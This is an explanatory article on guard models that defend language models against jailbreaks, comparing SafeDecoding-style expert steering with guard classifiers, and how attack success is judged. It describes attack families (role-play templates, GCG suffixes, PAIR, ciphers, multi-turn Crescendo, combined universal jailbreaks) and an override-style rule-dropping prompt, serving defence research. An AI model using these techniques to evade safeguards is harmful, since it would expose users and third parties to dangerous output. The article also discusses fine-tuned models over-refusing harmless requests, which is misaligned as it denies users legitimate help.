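# Guard models fine-tuned to refuse jailbreak prompts, and their use to steer or filter a target model

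## Jailbreak prompts and the two uses of a guard model

A guard model is a language model that developers fine-tune to refuse or recognise harmful requests and then run beside a target model, which answers the user. The target has usually had its own safety training and refuses a plain request for, say, working malware. People write jailbreak prompts to get the answer anyway, and the guard model is there for the cases that the target's training misses. Developers use guard models in two ways. One kind, called an expert model, steers the target by changing the probabilities from which it picks its next word. The other, a guard classifier, labels requests or answers as safe or unsafe, and the system filters out anything labelled unsafe.

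### Writing one token at a time

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, x₁ … xₙ₋₁, the model computes a score f(v) for every token v in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one:

p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁) = exp(f(xₙ)) / Σᵥ exp(f(v))

The resulting probabilities are the token distribution. A decoding rule picks one token from it, and the system appends that token to the text. The model then runs again on the longer text until it produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, usually after discarding the unlikely ones. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p.

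On this view, a jailbreak works by making a compliant opening more likely than a refusal. In *SafeDecoding*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) examined the token distributions of Vicuna-7B, a small open chat model that is now obsolete, during an attack. "Sure" was by far the most likely first token, but "I", "Sorry" and "As", which typically open a refusal, were still among the top candidates. Suppose, with invented figures, that "Sure" has a probability of 0.85 and the refusal openings share 0.10. Greedy decoding then always picks "Sure", while sampling starts a refusal in about one answer out of ten. The first few tokens matter a lot because each becomes part of the input for the next, so an answer that begins with "Sure" tends to go on helpfully. Steering tries to make the refusal openings more likely again.

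Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, so that its token distributions shift towards the answers in that set. Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a lot of compute. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. For a d × d weight matrix W, LoRA learns a d × r matrix B and an r × d matrix A, with r much smaller than d. The model then computes with W + (α/r)BA, where α is a fixed scaling constant. For d = 4,096 and r = 16, the added matrices hold about 131,000 numbers, less than one per cent of the 16.8 million in W. Xu and colleagues used r = 16 and could fine-tune each of their expert models within a minute.

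An expert made from the target in this way also keeps the target's vocabulary, so developers can compare the two models' token distributions entry by entry. They train a guard classifier with the same technique but different examples. The classifier learns to produce a label, and the probability it gives to "unsafe" serves as its score.

### The main families of attack

In a 2026 post on the safeguards of its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic describes jailbreaks as unusual ways of prompting a model to bypass its safeguards. This covers many techniques, which researchers classify in different ways, but most of the attacks in the literature on guard models belong to one of five families.

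Hand-written templates are the oldest kind of jailbreak prompt. An attack template is text with a slot for the harmful request, typically an instruction to play a character without rules or to continue a story. The best-known examples are the "Do Anything Now" prompts that users shared for ChatGPT. DeepInception is a template that places the request inside several layers of fiction. The GPTFuzzer templates are 77 hand-written templates from the internet. GPTFuzzer is a program that mutates such templates to produce new ones.

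Other attacks optimise the prompt. GCG searches for a suffix that makes the target as likely as possible to begin its reply by complying. The search uses the target's gradients, so it requires access to the weights, and the resulting suffix usually looks like gibberish. AutoDAN starts from hand-written templates and improves them with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the result readable.

A third family of attacks uses another language model to rewrite the prompt. In PAIR, an attacker model writes a prompt, a judge model scores the target's answer, and the attacker model revises the prompt based on the score. PAIR doesn't need access to the target's weights.

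Encodings keep a request's meaning but change its form, for instance by putting it into a cipher, source code, or a language in which the target has had little safety training, such as Zulu, an example given in *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025).

Multi-turn attacks spread a forbidden request over a conversation. Crescendo, which Microsoft researchers described in 2024, begins with harmless questions and gradually moves towards the forbidden one. Kumari reports in *Explained* that Microsoft said the attack could get past safety filters in fewer than ten exchanges.

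*Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey that now covers the period to 2026, adds to the list attacks that autonomous agents carry out and attacks that exploit a model's reasoning. Attackers also combine techniques. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) assembled 67 building blocks, mostly from public sources, and calculated that the valid combinations produce more than 100 million prompt variants. Any training set will contain only a small fraction of these, so a guard model has to generalise from the attacks it was trained on.

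### One request through both designs

Take a user who wants instructions for breaking into a company's network and wraps the request in a role-play template.

In a steered system, the target and the expert both receive the whole prompt. The target's most likely first token is "Sure", while the expert, fine-tuned on refusals, is more likely to begin with "I" or "Sorry". The system combines the two distributions by a fixed formula, and if the expert gives those tokens a high enough probability, the answer begins as a refusal. SafeDecoding, the standard example of this design, combines the distributions for only the first few tokens and then lets the target finish alone. The user receives a refusal from the target, and no step explicitly labels the prompt as a jailbreak.

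In a filtered system, the guard classifier first scores the prompt. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system returns a stock refusal without passing the prompt to the target. Otherwise the target answers as usual, and the system may also check the answer before the user sees it. Rapid Response takes this approach, fine-tuning a classifier on jailbreaks that defenders have already observed. Wang and colleagues formally define an attack as successful if the guard allows the prompt or answer it inspects and the answer is harmful. The attacker therefore needs a single prompt that gets past both the filter and the target's own training.

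| | Expert model (steering) | Guard classifier (filtering) |
|---|---|---|
| Output | A token distribution | A label or score |
| Effect on the target | Shifts its choice of tokens | None; the system blocks or passes the text |
| Access required | The target's token probabilities | Only the text of the prompt or answer |
| An error on a harmless request | A needless refusal or a worse answer | A blocked request or answer |

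The same model can do well in one role and badly in the other. Xu and colleagues asked their expert for Vicuna to classify prompts instead of steering the answers. With the expert as a classifier, DeepInception still succeeded 98 per cent of the time and AutoDAN 70 per cent, whereas steering reduced both rates to zero. On Llama 2, the classifier version changed almost nothing, partly because the model often ignored the instruction to classify and responded to the harmful query itself. This is a poor test of filtering, since the expert had been trained to refuse prompts, not to label them. But it does show that a model that readily refuses jailbreak prompts may still fail to recognise them when asked to classify.

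The word "calibration" has a different meaning for each design. Output calibration is another name for steering, in which the expert adjusts the target's token distribution. Confidence calibration is how closely a classifier's probabilities match actual frequencies. If a guard classifier gives each of 100 prompts a 90 per cent probability of being unsafe, about 90 of them should be unsafe; if only 60 are, the classifier is overconfident. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reviews earlier work which found that guard classifiers tend to be overconfident, and more so under jailbreak attacks. A filter can still work with a somewhat overconfident classifier, because its threshold only needs to separate safe prompts from unsafe ones. Overconfidence becomes a problem when an operator sets the threshold using ordinary traffic and the scores then shift under attack.

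### Attack success rate and its judges

Nearly every claim about these defences relies on the attack success rate, the share of attack prompts that obtain a harmful answer. This rate depends mostly on who or what decides that an answer is harmful, but also on how many tries an attack gets. In *JailbreakRadar*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024) took one answer per prompt for most of the 17 attacks they compared, but they generated 50 for an attack that varies the decoding settings and counted a success if any was harmful.

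The cheapest judge to run is a list of refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". An answer that contains one of them counts as a failed attack, and any other answer counts as a success. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) applied a list of 30 phrases to about 215,000 answers, which would have been expensive with any other judge. But an answer can avoid every refusal phrase and still be useless to the attacker. In the results of Xu and colleagues, for example, DeepInception had a 10 per cent success rate against undefended Llama 2, and the rate rose to 40 per cent with a defence that splits the words of the prompt into smaller pieces. Yet when GPT-4 scored the same answers for harm from 1 to 5, the average was 1.18 without the defence and 1.16 with it. Presumably the model wandered off the subject more often with the defence,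 and those answers counted as successes because they contained no refusal phrase.

Keyword lists can also undercount successful jailbreaks. When Xu and colleagues steered Guanaco, another open model of the time, the keyword judge gave DeepInception a 2 per cent success rate, but the average harm score was 2.54. Some answers probably opened with a refusal and then complied, a pattern found in 31 of 250 responses in the same experiments. This error matters for steering because steered answers tend to begin with the phrases the keyword judge looks for. A low success rate by keywords is therefore weak evidence for a steering defence unless it is reported with a harm score.

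Researchers have measured the problem directly. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) compared judges on 100 prompts and answers, of which about half were jailbreaks, and found that the keyword judge from the original GCG work had a false positive rate of 23 per cent. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) dropped keyword matching altogether after frequent misjudgments in pilot runs. (A false positive of a judge is a failed attack that it counts as a success. The false positive of a guard classifier, a harmless request that it blocks, is a different thing, and the name for it here is over-refusal.)

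The usual alternative is to have a language model judge the answer, though how well this works is disputed. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) tested six such judges on two sets of human-labelled answers. The best, JADES, breaks the harmful request into parts and scores the answer on each. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3 per cent of the first set and 95.2 per cent of the second. JailbreakBench's judge, which gives a single overall verdict, did much worse. On the second set, which contained no outright refusals, only 64.7 per cent of the answers it marked as successful had also been labelled successful by humans.

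*A Coin Flip for Safety* is far more pessimistic. It tested four judges against 6,642 human labels of answers from four open models under several attacks, and the judges performed little better than chance. On answers by Llama-3.1-8B to plain harmful requests, the classifier from the HarmBench benchmark was right only 45 per cent of the time. Such errors can greatly change the rankings of attacks. Best-of-N, an attack that tries many small random variations of a prompt until the judge reports a success, had the highest success rate in one comparison but the lowest after the paper corrected for the judge's false positives.

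Much of the difference between the two studies' results probably comes from which answers they included. The pessimistic study labelled only answers that another automatic judge had already marked as harmful. This removed the plain refusals that any judge gets right, so its figures describe the hard cases. Mu's first set included refusals, but the second excluded them and the better judges still did well, so selection may not explain the whole difference. Language-model judges seem good enough to tell a working defence from a useless one, but not to rank two defences a few percentage points apart.

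Evaluating filters raises a further difficulty because the judge is often a safety classifier too. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found kinds of request on which almost all its judges gave the same wrong verdict. If the filter and the judge make the same mistake, a harmful answer can pass the filter and be recorded as harmless. Some studies of filters avoid judging answers and instead report the share of attacks that pass the guard. This share is not an attack success rate, because the target may still refuse a prompt that the guard lets through.

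### Four grades of novelty

A success rate also means little unless the reader knows how new the attacks were to the guard model, because "unseen" can mean four different things.

The mildest test puts a new harmful request in a jailbreak template that appeared in the guard model's training data. A guard classifier can pass this test by memorising the template, without learning anything about harm.

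The next type of jailbreak prompt is a variant of a known template: a paraphrase, a mutation, or the same trick in a new setting. In tests on models that are now obsolete, Chu and colleagues found that attacks that start from existing templates were strong against undefended targets, but that even lightweight defence models stopped them completely because the resulting prompts resembled one another. A more thorough rewrite is harder to catch. Timm and colleagues adapted public techniques instead of copying them because they expected providers to patch the exact prompts that circulate widely, but the underlying mechanism to keep working.

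An attack family is new to a guard model if it shares no mechanism with the attacks in that model's training data. For example, ciphers and slow multi-turn conversations are new to a guard model trained only on role-play templates. The date of the attack doesn't matter, so DeepInception, from 2023, is new to any guard model whose training data contained no fictional framing.

An adaptive attack is one that the attacker develops against the defended system, using knowledge of the defence or feedback from it. It differs from other attacks in that the attacker can keep trying, with old or new templates, until something gets through. The feedback has to come from the system with its guard in place, so a GCG suffix that someone optimises against the unguarded target and then replays against the defended system is not adaptive, even though a long search produced it.

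Attackers do not always need to search iteratively against the target. Timm and colleagues excluded all such methods and tested 1,000 random combinations of fixed techniques on four flagship models in July 2026. They counted a prompt as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than 75 per cent of the harmful requests in at least one of five domains, and found 63 for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not test how either would fare against an adaptive attack.

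## Training the expert model to refuse

An expert model needs little training data. Xu and colleagues trained each SafeDecoding expert on at most 72 examples, none of which contained a jailbreak prompt. The experts still refuse most jailbreaks, but they also refuse many harmless requests. Research from 2025 and 2026 helps explain both results, although most of it concerns models that answer users directly rather than experts used to steer another model.

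### The SafeDecoding recipe

Training starts with 36 harmful queries in 18 categories, including fraud, weapons, self-harm and animal abuse. Xu and colleagues based the categories on earlier red-teaming research, in which people try to provoke harmful answers. They avoided requests and wording similar to those in AdvBench, the set of harmful requests behind most of their test attacks, so that the expert could not pass the tests by memorizing the questions.

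The target model then answers each query twice, using sampling with a top-p of 0.9 and a temperature of 0.7. (The temperature divides the scores f(v) before the softmax, and values below 1 favour the likelier tokens.) These settings leave enough randomness for the two answers to differ. GPT-4 then judges whether each answer explicitly rejects the request, replying "Yes" or "No" based on the query and the answer. Only pairs with a "Yes" enter the training set, so it contains at most 72 pairs, and fewer if the target complies with some of the queries.

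Fine-tuning on these pairs makes the refusals more probable, token by token. For a query x and a refusal y₁ … y_T, the standard loss is

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

and each update changes the weights so as to reduce it. The scaling constant α is 64, so with LoRA's rank of 16 the model multiplies the added matrices by 64/16 = 4. Training goes through the data twice, one pair at a time, which makes 144 updates at most. The learning rate, which controls the size of each update, is 0.002. That is high: a 2026 experiment with the same LoRA rank, described below, used a rate twenty times lower. The training set also contains no helpful answers, so nothing in the loss penalises the expert for refusing a harmless request.

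The recipe assumes that the target can already refuse. One of the five targets, Dolphin, is an "uncensored" version of Llama 2 that seldom does. Xu and colleagues therefore changed its system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes the user's text, to tell it to reject every request, and trained the expert on its responses. Steering worked much less well on Dolphin than on the other four. By the keyword judge, it reduced the success rate of plain AdvBench requests only from 90 to 66 per cent, and DeepInception succeeded every time with or without it. This fits the idea that steering amplifies refusals that the target is already fairly likely to produce, and so works less well when they are less likely.

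### Refusals in the target's own words

Xu and colleagues avoided fine-tuning on refusals from public datasets because this often changes a model's token distribution considerably, especially for the first few tokens. These datasets contain many thousands of refusals and would have been easier to use.

The wording of the expert's refusals matters because SafeDecoding chooses only among tokens that both the expert and the target rank highly. It goes down the two rankings until it finds at least five tokens in common. Suppose that the target usually refuses with "I cannot", while refusals in a public dataset usually begin with "Unfortunately". An expert trained on that dataset ranks "Unfortunately" first, but the target may rank it much lower. If the rest of the rankings also differ, SafeDecoding has to search far down both lists to find five shared tokens, and some of them may be ungrammatical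 or meaningless in context. An expert trained on the target's own refusals mostly keeps the same candidates and changes their probabilities.

The argument is plausible, but Xu and colleagues cite earlier work for the shift and don't test an expert trained on public refusals. They also trained a "universal" expert from Vicuna on data collected from several models, and it protected Vicuna, Llama 2 and Guanaco about as well as each model's own expert did. This suggests that text from other models does no harm as long as the training data also includes the wording that the target tends to use.

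Researchers who train the target itself to be safer have come to favour self-written refusals for a different reason, to preserve the model's other abilities. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) argues that responses from outside can teach safety effectively but may pull a model away from the way it normally answers. As a compromise, *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) prompts the model to rewrite each external refusal in its own words, then trains it on the rewritten version. *ThinkSafe* (2026) compared self-generated safety data with data from larger models of the same family. On a DeepSeek reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, self-generated data improved reasoning more per unit of safety improvement than data from an 8-billion-parameter teacher. On a smaller Qwen model, however, safety and reasoning moved in opposite directions with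 either source.

The evidence is mixed on whether training a model on its own refusals protects it better against jailbreaks than training it on another model's. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, collected harmful requests that a model refused in plain form but answered inside a jailbreak prompt. They then trained the model to respond to the jailbreak with the refusal it had given to the plain request. For comparison, they trained on responses from the previous generation of the same model family. Neither source was consistently better against jailbreaks. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered significantly more harmless prompts that resembled attacks after training on responses from Gemini 2.0 Flash than after training on its own. But the older responses consistently led to lower scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Self-written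 refusals therefore somewhat help preserve the general abilities of a model that answers users directly, but they do not clearly make it safer. None of these experiments tests Xu and colleagues' own reason, the overlap between two token distributions, which matters only for steering.

### Plain queries, jailbreak prompts and harmless look-alikes

SafeDecoding fine-tunes its expert on 36 plain harmful requests. None of them uses a role-play template, a GCG suffix or a story within a story, so every attack family in the tests is absent from the training data. Developers can also use jailbreak prompts paired with refusals, and harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks paired with ordinary answers.

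The clearest comparison of all three is in *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), which used the now-obsolete Llama 2 7B. The paper introduced WildJailbreak, a dataset of 262,000 prompts with responses. About 50,000 prompts are plain harmful requests, and another 50,000 are plain harmless requests that involve sensitive subjects or contain alarming words. To make the jailbreak prompts, the researchers collected tactics from real conversations between users and chatbots, then had a language model rewrite each harmful request using two to seven of these tactics. They rewrote the harmless requests in the same way. One rewritten harmless request tells the model that it need not follow its earlier rules and introduces a code word, then asks why left-handed people might face disadvantages in some professions. *WildGuard* (2024) used the same four types of prompt to train a guard classifier.

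The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 2 on 300,000 ordinary instructions, from which they had removed all refusals, together with different parts of WildJailbreak. The first three columns of figures in the table are attack success rates, and the last is the share of harmless look-alikes that the model refused, all in per cent.

| Safety data added | Plain harmful requests | WildJailbreak attacks | "Do Anything Now" prompts | Look-alikes refused |
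|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1 | 71.0 | 66.0 | 0.8 |
| Plain harmful requests | 5.0 | 58.2 | 49.3 | 2.0 |
| Jailbreak prompts | 32.1 | 1.0 | 44.3 | 54.8 |
| Jailbreak prompts and harmless look-alikes | 20.8 | 2.5 | 16.0 | 2.8 |
| All four types | 3.1 | 1.7 | 14.0 | 1.6 |

Training on plain harmful requests taught the model to refuse them but had only a modest effect on jailbreaks. Training on jailbreak prompts stopped nearly all the WildJailbreak attacks, but the model then refused more than half of the harmless prompts that resembled them, presumably because it had learned to refuse anything written in the style of an attack. Adding harmless prompts of this kind to the training data almost eliminated these mistaken refusals and let through only slightly more attacks.

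Adding harmless look-alikes to the training data also reduced the success rate of "Do Anything Now" prompts, which did not come from the WildJailbreak generator, from 44.3 to 16.0 per cent. A model that cannot rely on a prompt's style has to rely more on what the prompt requests, and that probably carries over to unfamiliar templates. Part of the improvement may come from the larger amount of data. The very low figures for WildJailbreak attacks and look-alikes are weaker evidence, since the same procedure generated the training and test prompts.

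Later work on newer models has found that the look-alikes help but solve less of the problem. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) took 5,000 jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak and sampled 64 answers to each from Llama-3-8B. Three guard classifiers voted on whether each answer was harmful. For training, the researchers kept the 2,388 prompts that drew both harmful and safe answers, and paired each with one of the model's own safe answers. This method is close to SafeDecoding's, except that the prompts are jailbreaks.

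Training on the half of these prompts that had most often produced harmful answers cut the attack success rate on WildJailbreak's test set from 11.5 to 2.1 per cent. It also raised the refusal rate from 22.4 to 83.8 per cent on harmless look-alikes and from 4.5 to 32.0 per cent on plain harmless prompts. To check whether any fine-tuning would cause this over-refusal, Gupta and colleagues trained a model on the same number of ordinary harmless prompts. It refused 32.4 per cent of the look-alikes and 4.7 per cent of the plain prompts, so most of the over-refusal came from the jailbreak data.

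When Gupta and colleagues alternated the jailbreak prompts with an equal number of look-alikes in training, the model refused 49.0 per cent of the test look-alikes and 14.3 per cent of plain harmless prompts. The attack success rate rose to 5.1 per cent. A smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, showed the same pattern but refused more. It refused 90.0 per cent of look-alikes after training on jailbreak prompts alone, and 66.2 per cent after training on the mixture. The choice of jailbreak prompts also mattered. When the larger model was trained on a random half of the prompts, again mixed with look-alikes, the attack success rate was 7.9 per cent, but the model refused only 30.0 per cent of look-alikes. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the hardest prompts make a model more likely to refuse anything that resembles a jailbreak, while a broader selection teaches it to make finer distinctions.

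It isn't obvious why the look-alikes worked so much better in 2024, but the amount of data is one likely reason. The earlier experiment used 50,000 examples of each type among hundreds of thousands of normal answers, whereas Gupta and colleagues used about 1,200 of each and nothing else. The starting points also differed, since Llama-3-8B already had safety training and refused more than a fifth of the look-alikes before the experiment began.

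The same over-refusal appears in a much larger commercial model. Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on around a thousand jailbreak prompts paired with its own refusals. The attack success rate on ClearHarm, a set of clearly harmful requests in jailbreak form, fell from 67.8 to 2.9 per cent, but the trained model answered only 75.5 per cent of prompts from two test sets of harmless requests that look harmful. The researchers had left out harmless training data to compare methods in isolation, and expected a suitable mixture to fix the over-refusal. The Llama 3 evidence suggests that adding a small amount of harmless data would fix part of it.

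### Why refusals spread to harmless requests

A harmful query consists mostly of harmless words. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* that fine-tuning teaches the model to associate refusal with all of these harmless words, including the subject of the request and stock phrases such as "Can you help me". They call the harmless parts refusal triggers.

To test this, they had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each training query while keeping everything else. A request for ways to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one for ways to open the cabinet and retrieve the documents legally. They then fine-tuned an uncensored version of Llama 3 with the loss

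L = λ Σ ℓ(harmful query, refusal) + (1 − λ) Σ ℓ(harmless query, answer)

where ℓ is the loss on a single example and λ sets the balance between the two kinds of data. The model refused 3.6 per cent of the cleaned-up queries before training. With λ = 1, where only the refusals count, it refused all of them. With λ = 0.2 it still refused 71.4 per cent. Looser paraphrases that kept only the general subject, such as obtaining documents safely from an office, gave 96.4 per cent and 45.4 per cent.

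SafeDecoding's expert corresponds to λ = 1, since its training set contains only harmful queries and refusals. The queries cover 18 categories, and their harmless parts must overlap with many ordinary requests.

The same mechanism explains why the choice of harmless data matters more than the amount. Xue and colleagues compared about 22,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, with 248 examples built from the cleaned-up queries. The uncensored Llama 3 refused 95.8 per cent of school mathematics problems after training with Alpaca as the harmless data, but only 1.0 per cent after training with the 248 examples. On a harder test of harmless requests that sound toxic, refusals fell from 99.9 to 59.2 per cent. Safety got somewhat worse, with the attack success rate on one set of harmful requests rising from 1.4 to 8.0 per cent. The study identified refusals by keywords, so the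 exact rates are uncertain, but occasional misclassification can't explain a difference as large as the one on mathematics.

### The expert alone and as a classifier

Because the expert refuses jailbreaks so readily, a developer might let it answer users directly or use it to decide which prompts to block. Xu and colleagues tried both with their expert for Vicuna-7B. The table compares the results with the undefended target and with steering. The keyword judge determined the attack success rates, which are in per cent. MT-Bench rates answers to ordinary tasks, such as writing, mathematics and coding, from 1 to 10.

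| | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | DeepInception | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target without a defence | 100 | 88 | 88 | 100 | 6.70 |
| Expert alone | 8 | 8 | 18 | 0 | 3.46 |
| Expert as a classifier | 30 | 70 | 8 | 98 | Not reported |
| Steering | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 6.63 |

On its own, the expert stops most of the attacks. GPT-4's harm scores agree with the keyword judge here, averaging between 1.04 and 1.34 on the scale from 1 to 5. But the MT-Bench score falls by almost half, because the expert tends to refuse harmless prompts too. On a second benchmark, Just-Eval, the helpfulness rating drops from 4.25 to 2.61 out of 5, while clarity only drops from 4.78 to 4.23, as one would expect from clear, polite refusals.

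The expert's success against jailbreaks is surprising given the WildJailbreak results, in which training on 50,000 plain harmful requests with refusals gave only modest protection. The judges and attacks differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap is probably too large to be explained by that. The training mix probably matters more. Llama 2 was trained on those refusals alongside 300,000 ordinary instructions with helpful answers, which taught it to refuse only plainly harmful requests. The expert was trained only on refusals, at a high learning rate, and seems to resist unfamiliar jailbreaks largely because it has become inclined to refuse in general, rather than because it recognises the harmful request inside them.

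The classifier results support this. The expert refused every DeepInception prompt when it answered directly, but let almost all of them through when used as a classifier. Its training had made certain opening words more likely after a request, and included no harmless prompts from which it could learn to tell the two kinds apart. PAIR is the exception, since it succeeded less often against the classifier (8 per cent) than against the expert alone (18 per cent).

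The expert's answers are therefore too unhelpful to show to users, and its verdicts are too unreliable to block prompts. Its token distribution is still useful, because steering needs only the higher probability that the expert gives to refusal openings. When Xu and colleagues used it for just the first two tokens, attack success rates were no higher than the expert's own, and the MT-Bench score stayed within about one per cent of the undefended model's.

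Their explanation for the small loss of helpfulness is that both models respond positively to a harmless query, so combining them changes little. This can't be the whole explanation, because an expert that responded positively to harmless queries would score higher than 3.46 on MT-Bench. The short intervention presumably helps as well. The target model writes everything after the second token, so an answer that opens with "I" or "As" can still turn into a useful one if the target does not go on to refuse.

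*SafeSteer* (2026) shows that a model can be a useful source of refusals even if it refuses almost everything. The method trains a student model with the help of a safety teacher. The teacher refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions, yet on all four models tested the student learned to be safer without over-refusing. SafeSteer limits where the refusals apply through the student's training, whereas SafeDecoding has to rely on the target's own probabilities while it writes the answer. How well that works depends on the formula that combines the target's distribution with the expert's.

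## Steering by combining two token distributions

A jailbreak seldom eliminates the target model's chance of refusing. Xu and colleagues found that, under several attacks, the token distributions of Vicuna and Llama 2 still included refusals but assigned more probability to compliant openings.

Steering is possible because the refusal openings rank near the top of the target model's distribution. A nonzero probability alone means little, since the softmax gives one to every token. The system can therefore choose a refusal from tokens that are already likely under the target model, and it uses the expert to decide when to do so.

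### The combination rule

SafeDecoding chooses each steered token in four steps.

1. Run the target and the expert on the prompt and the answer so far, and rank the tokens of each model by probability.
2. Find the smallest k for which the two top-k lists have at least c tokens in common. Only these shared tokens remain as candidates.
3. Give each candidate x the score P(x) = p_target(x) + α(p_expert(x) − p_target(x)).
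4. Divide the scores by their sum, so that they add up to one, and pick a token with any of the usual decoding rules.

By default c is 5 and α is 3, and the system steers only the first two tokens. The target writes the rest alone, with greedy decoding in the main experiments.

Raising k by one adds one token to each list and creates at most two new matches, so the default leaves five or six candidates regardless of vocabulary size. Xu and colleagues keep only the tokens that appear on both lists because they expect the target's list to contain good answers to harmless requests and the expert's list to contain safe answers to harmful ones. They warn that setting c too low leaves few tokens to choose from and makes the answers less varied and less helpful.

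The constant α sets how far the scores move from the target towards the expert. At α = 0 they are the target's own probabilities, and at α = 1 they are the expert's. The default goes well past the expert, as is easier to see with the terms rearranged:

P(x) = α p_expert(x) − (α − 1) p_target(x)

With α = 3, this is three times the expert's probability minus twice the target's, so a high probability from the target lowers a candidate's score. It helps a token only in step 2, where it determines whether the token becomes a candidate. Xu and colleagues note that the formula resembles contrastive decoding, an earlier method that compares two models' predictions to produce more coherent text.

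### A jailbreak prompt worked through

The following example uses invented first-token probabilities from the two models for the earlier role-play prompt about breaking into a company's network. The last column shows the scores after setting negative ones to zero and then dividing by the sum.

| Token | Target | Expert | Score with α = 3 | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0.80 | 0.05 | −1.45 | 0 |
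| I | 0.10 | 0.60 | 1.60 | 0.65 |
| Sorry | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| As | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Here | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0 |

The search for candidates starts at k = 1, where the target's list contains only "Sure" and the expert's list contains only "I", so they share no tokens. At k = 2 they share "I", and at k = 3 they share "I" and "Sorry". At k = 4 they also share "Sure" and "As", and at k = 5 they share a fifth token, "Here", which completes the set.

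The score for "Sure" is 0.80 + 3 × (0.05 − 0.80) = −1.45, and the score for "I" is 0.10 + 3 × (0.60 − 0.10) = 1.60. Greedy decoding picks "I". The system appends it to the answer, runs both models again on the longer text and chooses the second token in the same way. If that token is "cannot", the target continues from "I cannot", the start of a refusal.

The scores in the table already add up to one, so step 4 alone would leave "Sure" with a meaningless probability of −1.45. Xu and colleagues do not specify how they handle negative scores. Setting them to zero is the simplest fix, but it is an assumption. Applying a softmax to the scores instead would give "I" a probability of 0.53 and "Sure" 0.025.

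In this example, greedy decoding picks "I" under either treatment. With sampling, the softmax version would still begin about one answer in forty with "Sure". Xu and colleagues report that the attack success rate rises somewhat as top-p sampling admits more tokens, and they attribute this to the system sampling the weakened harmful tokens again. But a token with a probability of exactly zero can't be sampled. The software may leave such tokens a small probability, some harmful tokens may have had positive scores to begin with, or the harmful tokens may have returned after the second token, when steering has ended.

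### How far the expert has to disagree

A candidate keeps a positive score only if α p_expert(x) > (α − 1) p_target(x), which means

p_expert(x) / p_target(x) > (α − 1)/α

With α = 3, a token's score is positive only if the expert assigns it more than two-thirds of the probability that the target does. If the target assigns "Sure" a probability of 0.80, the expert must assign it more than 0.53. The threshold is one-half with α = 2 and four-fifths with α = 5. At α = 1 or below, no score can be negative.

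The same algebra shows when a refusal overtakes a compliant opening. Call the target's lead the amount by which it prefers "Sure" to "I", and define the expert's lead in the same way. "I" gets the higher score if

expert's lead < (α − 1)/α × target's lead

In the worked example, the target's lead for "Sure" over "I" is 0.70, so "I" ranks above "Sure" whenever the expert's lead is below 0.47. The expert can therefore still prefer "Sure", as long as its preference is clearly weaker than the target's.

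This helps against jailbreaks because a disguised request may move the expert only part of the way towards refusing, and an average of the two models would miss that. The same property also makes the method sensitive to an expert that is too cautious.

### The same rule on a harmless prompt

When a user asks how to kill a process on a Linux computer, the expert may assign every token the same probability as the target does. The difference p_expert − p_target is then zero for every token, and the scores equal the target's probabilities for any value of α. Xu and colleagues have this case in mind when they argue that steering doesn't change responses to harmless requests.

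If the expert instead refuses as firmly as it refused the jailbreak, the figures match those in the earlier table and the user gets a refusal. The formula does not indicate whether the expert's refusal is justified.

A mild case is more surprising. Let the target keep the probabilities from the table, and let the word "kill" make the expert slightly uneasy:

| Token | Target | Expert | Score with α = 3 |
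|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| I | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| Sorry | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| As | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Here | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Both models prefer "Sure", the expert by about three to one, but greedy decoding picks "I" because the rule amplifies a small shift in the expert's probabilities. The answer may still be good, for example if it begins "I'd suggest the following command".

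Even with α = 3, the steered system is more helpful than an over-cautious expert like Vicuna's, partly because the target generates alone after the first two tokens. The shortlist of shared tokens is probably another reason.

Suppose a user asks for a short program. The expert ranks "I", the start of a refusal, first with a probability of 0.60, followed by the target's five most likely first tokens. The target ranks "I" twelfth. At k = 6, the two top-k lists share those five tokens, so the search stops before "I" becomes a candidate. The expert can then only reorder the helpful openings, not replace them with a refusal.

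This case also shows that the treatment of negative scores can matter under greedy decoding. Suppose the target gives the five openings probabilities of 0.40, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. The expert has moved most of its probability to "I" and gives each of the five only 40 per cent of its probability under the target. The scores then run from −0.32 for the target's most likely opening to −0.04 for its fifth. If the software sets negative scores to zero, no candidate is left. If it takes the highest raw score, it picks the least likely opening of the five. Dividing by the sum, which is also negative, restores the target's original proportions. A developer who implements the method has to decide how to handle negative scores, even though all five words are acceptable ways to begin.

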